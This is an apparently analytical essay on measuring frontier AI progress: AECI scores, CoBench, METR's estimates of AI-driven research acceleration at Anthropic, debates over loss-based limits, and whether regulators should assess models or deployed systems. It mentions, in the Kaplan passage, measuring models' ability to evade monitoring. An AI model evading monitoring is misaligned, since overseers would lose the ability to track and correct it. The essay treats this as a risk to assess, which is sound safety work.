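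By September, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on the AECI, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since returned to its earlier pace, though at a higher level. In its decision, Anthropic also relied on its staff's experience with the model and on CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose engineering problems that its staff had already solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its researchers to score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence that a model couldn't replace them, but a high score wouldn't prove that it could because the test covers only one part of the job. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, yet staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

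METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is less reassuring about the trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

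Anthropic had been looking for a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, METR's central estimate implies a pace of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one, which is below that threshold. The top of the interval implies 2.4 times, which is above it. An index this uncertain can justify a closer look, but it can't establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. It is also limited evidence about work without clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

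In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects more strongly to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not crossed the threshold, and cites METR's estimate from a few days before.

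OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures, which show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

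### Whether to assess models at all

Some people would assess only systems, because a trained model can't harm anyone until somebody connects it to something. The same model can help a student with algebra or reject job applicants, and these uses carry quite different risks. This is a good argument for many harms. For example, a recruitment tool's fairness depends on its instructions, the applications it receives and what the employer does with its output, so someone has to test the tool itself.

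Testing individual systems works less well for dangerous capabilities that many systems share. Fable 5.1 and Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in software, use the same weights as Mythos 5.1. Testing only Fable could miss what those weights can do with fewer safeguards. Developers can also give a model a new scaffold months after its release, leaving the original system test out of date. Testing the model with good elicitation gives some warning about future systems, though these tests also need repeating as scaffolds improve.

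Rules for models also let regulators act earlier. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes them as a shift from reactive to proactive governance but questions how enforceable they are. Acting earlier matters because developers have models that no customer can use. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that Kaplan's article includes an internal Anthropic model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public one. An assessment limited to products on sale would not cover the internal model until Anthropic released it.
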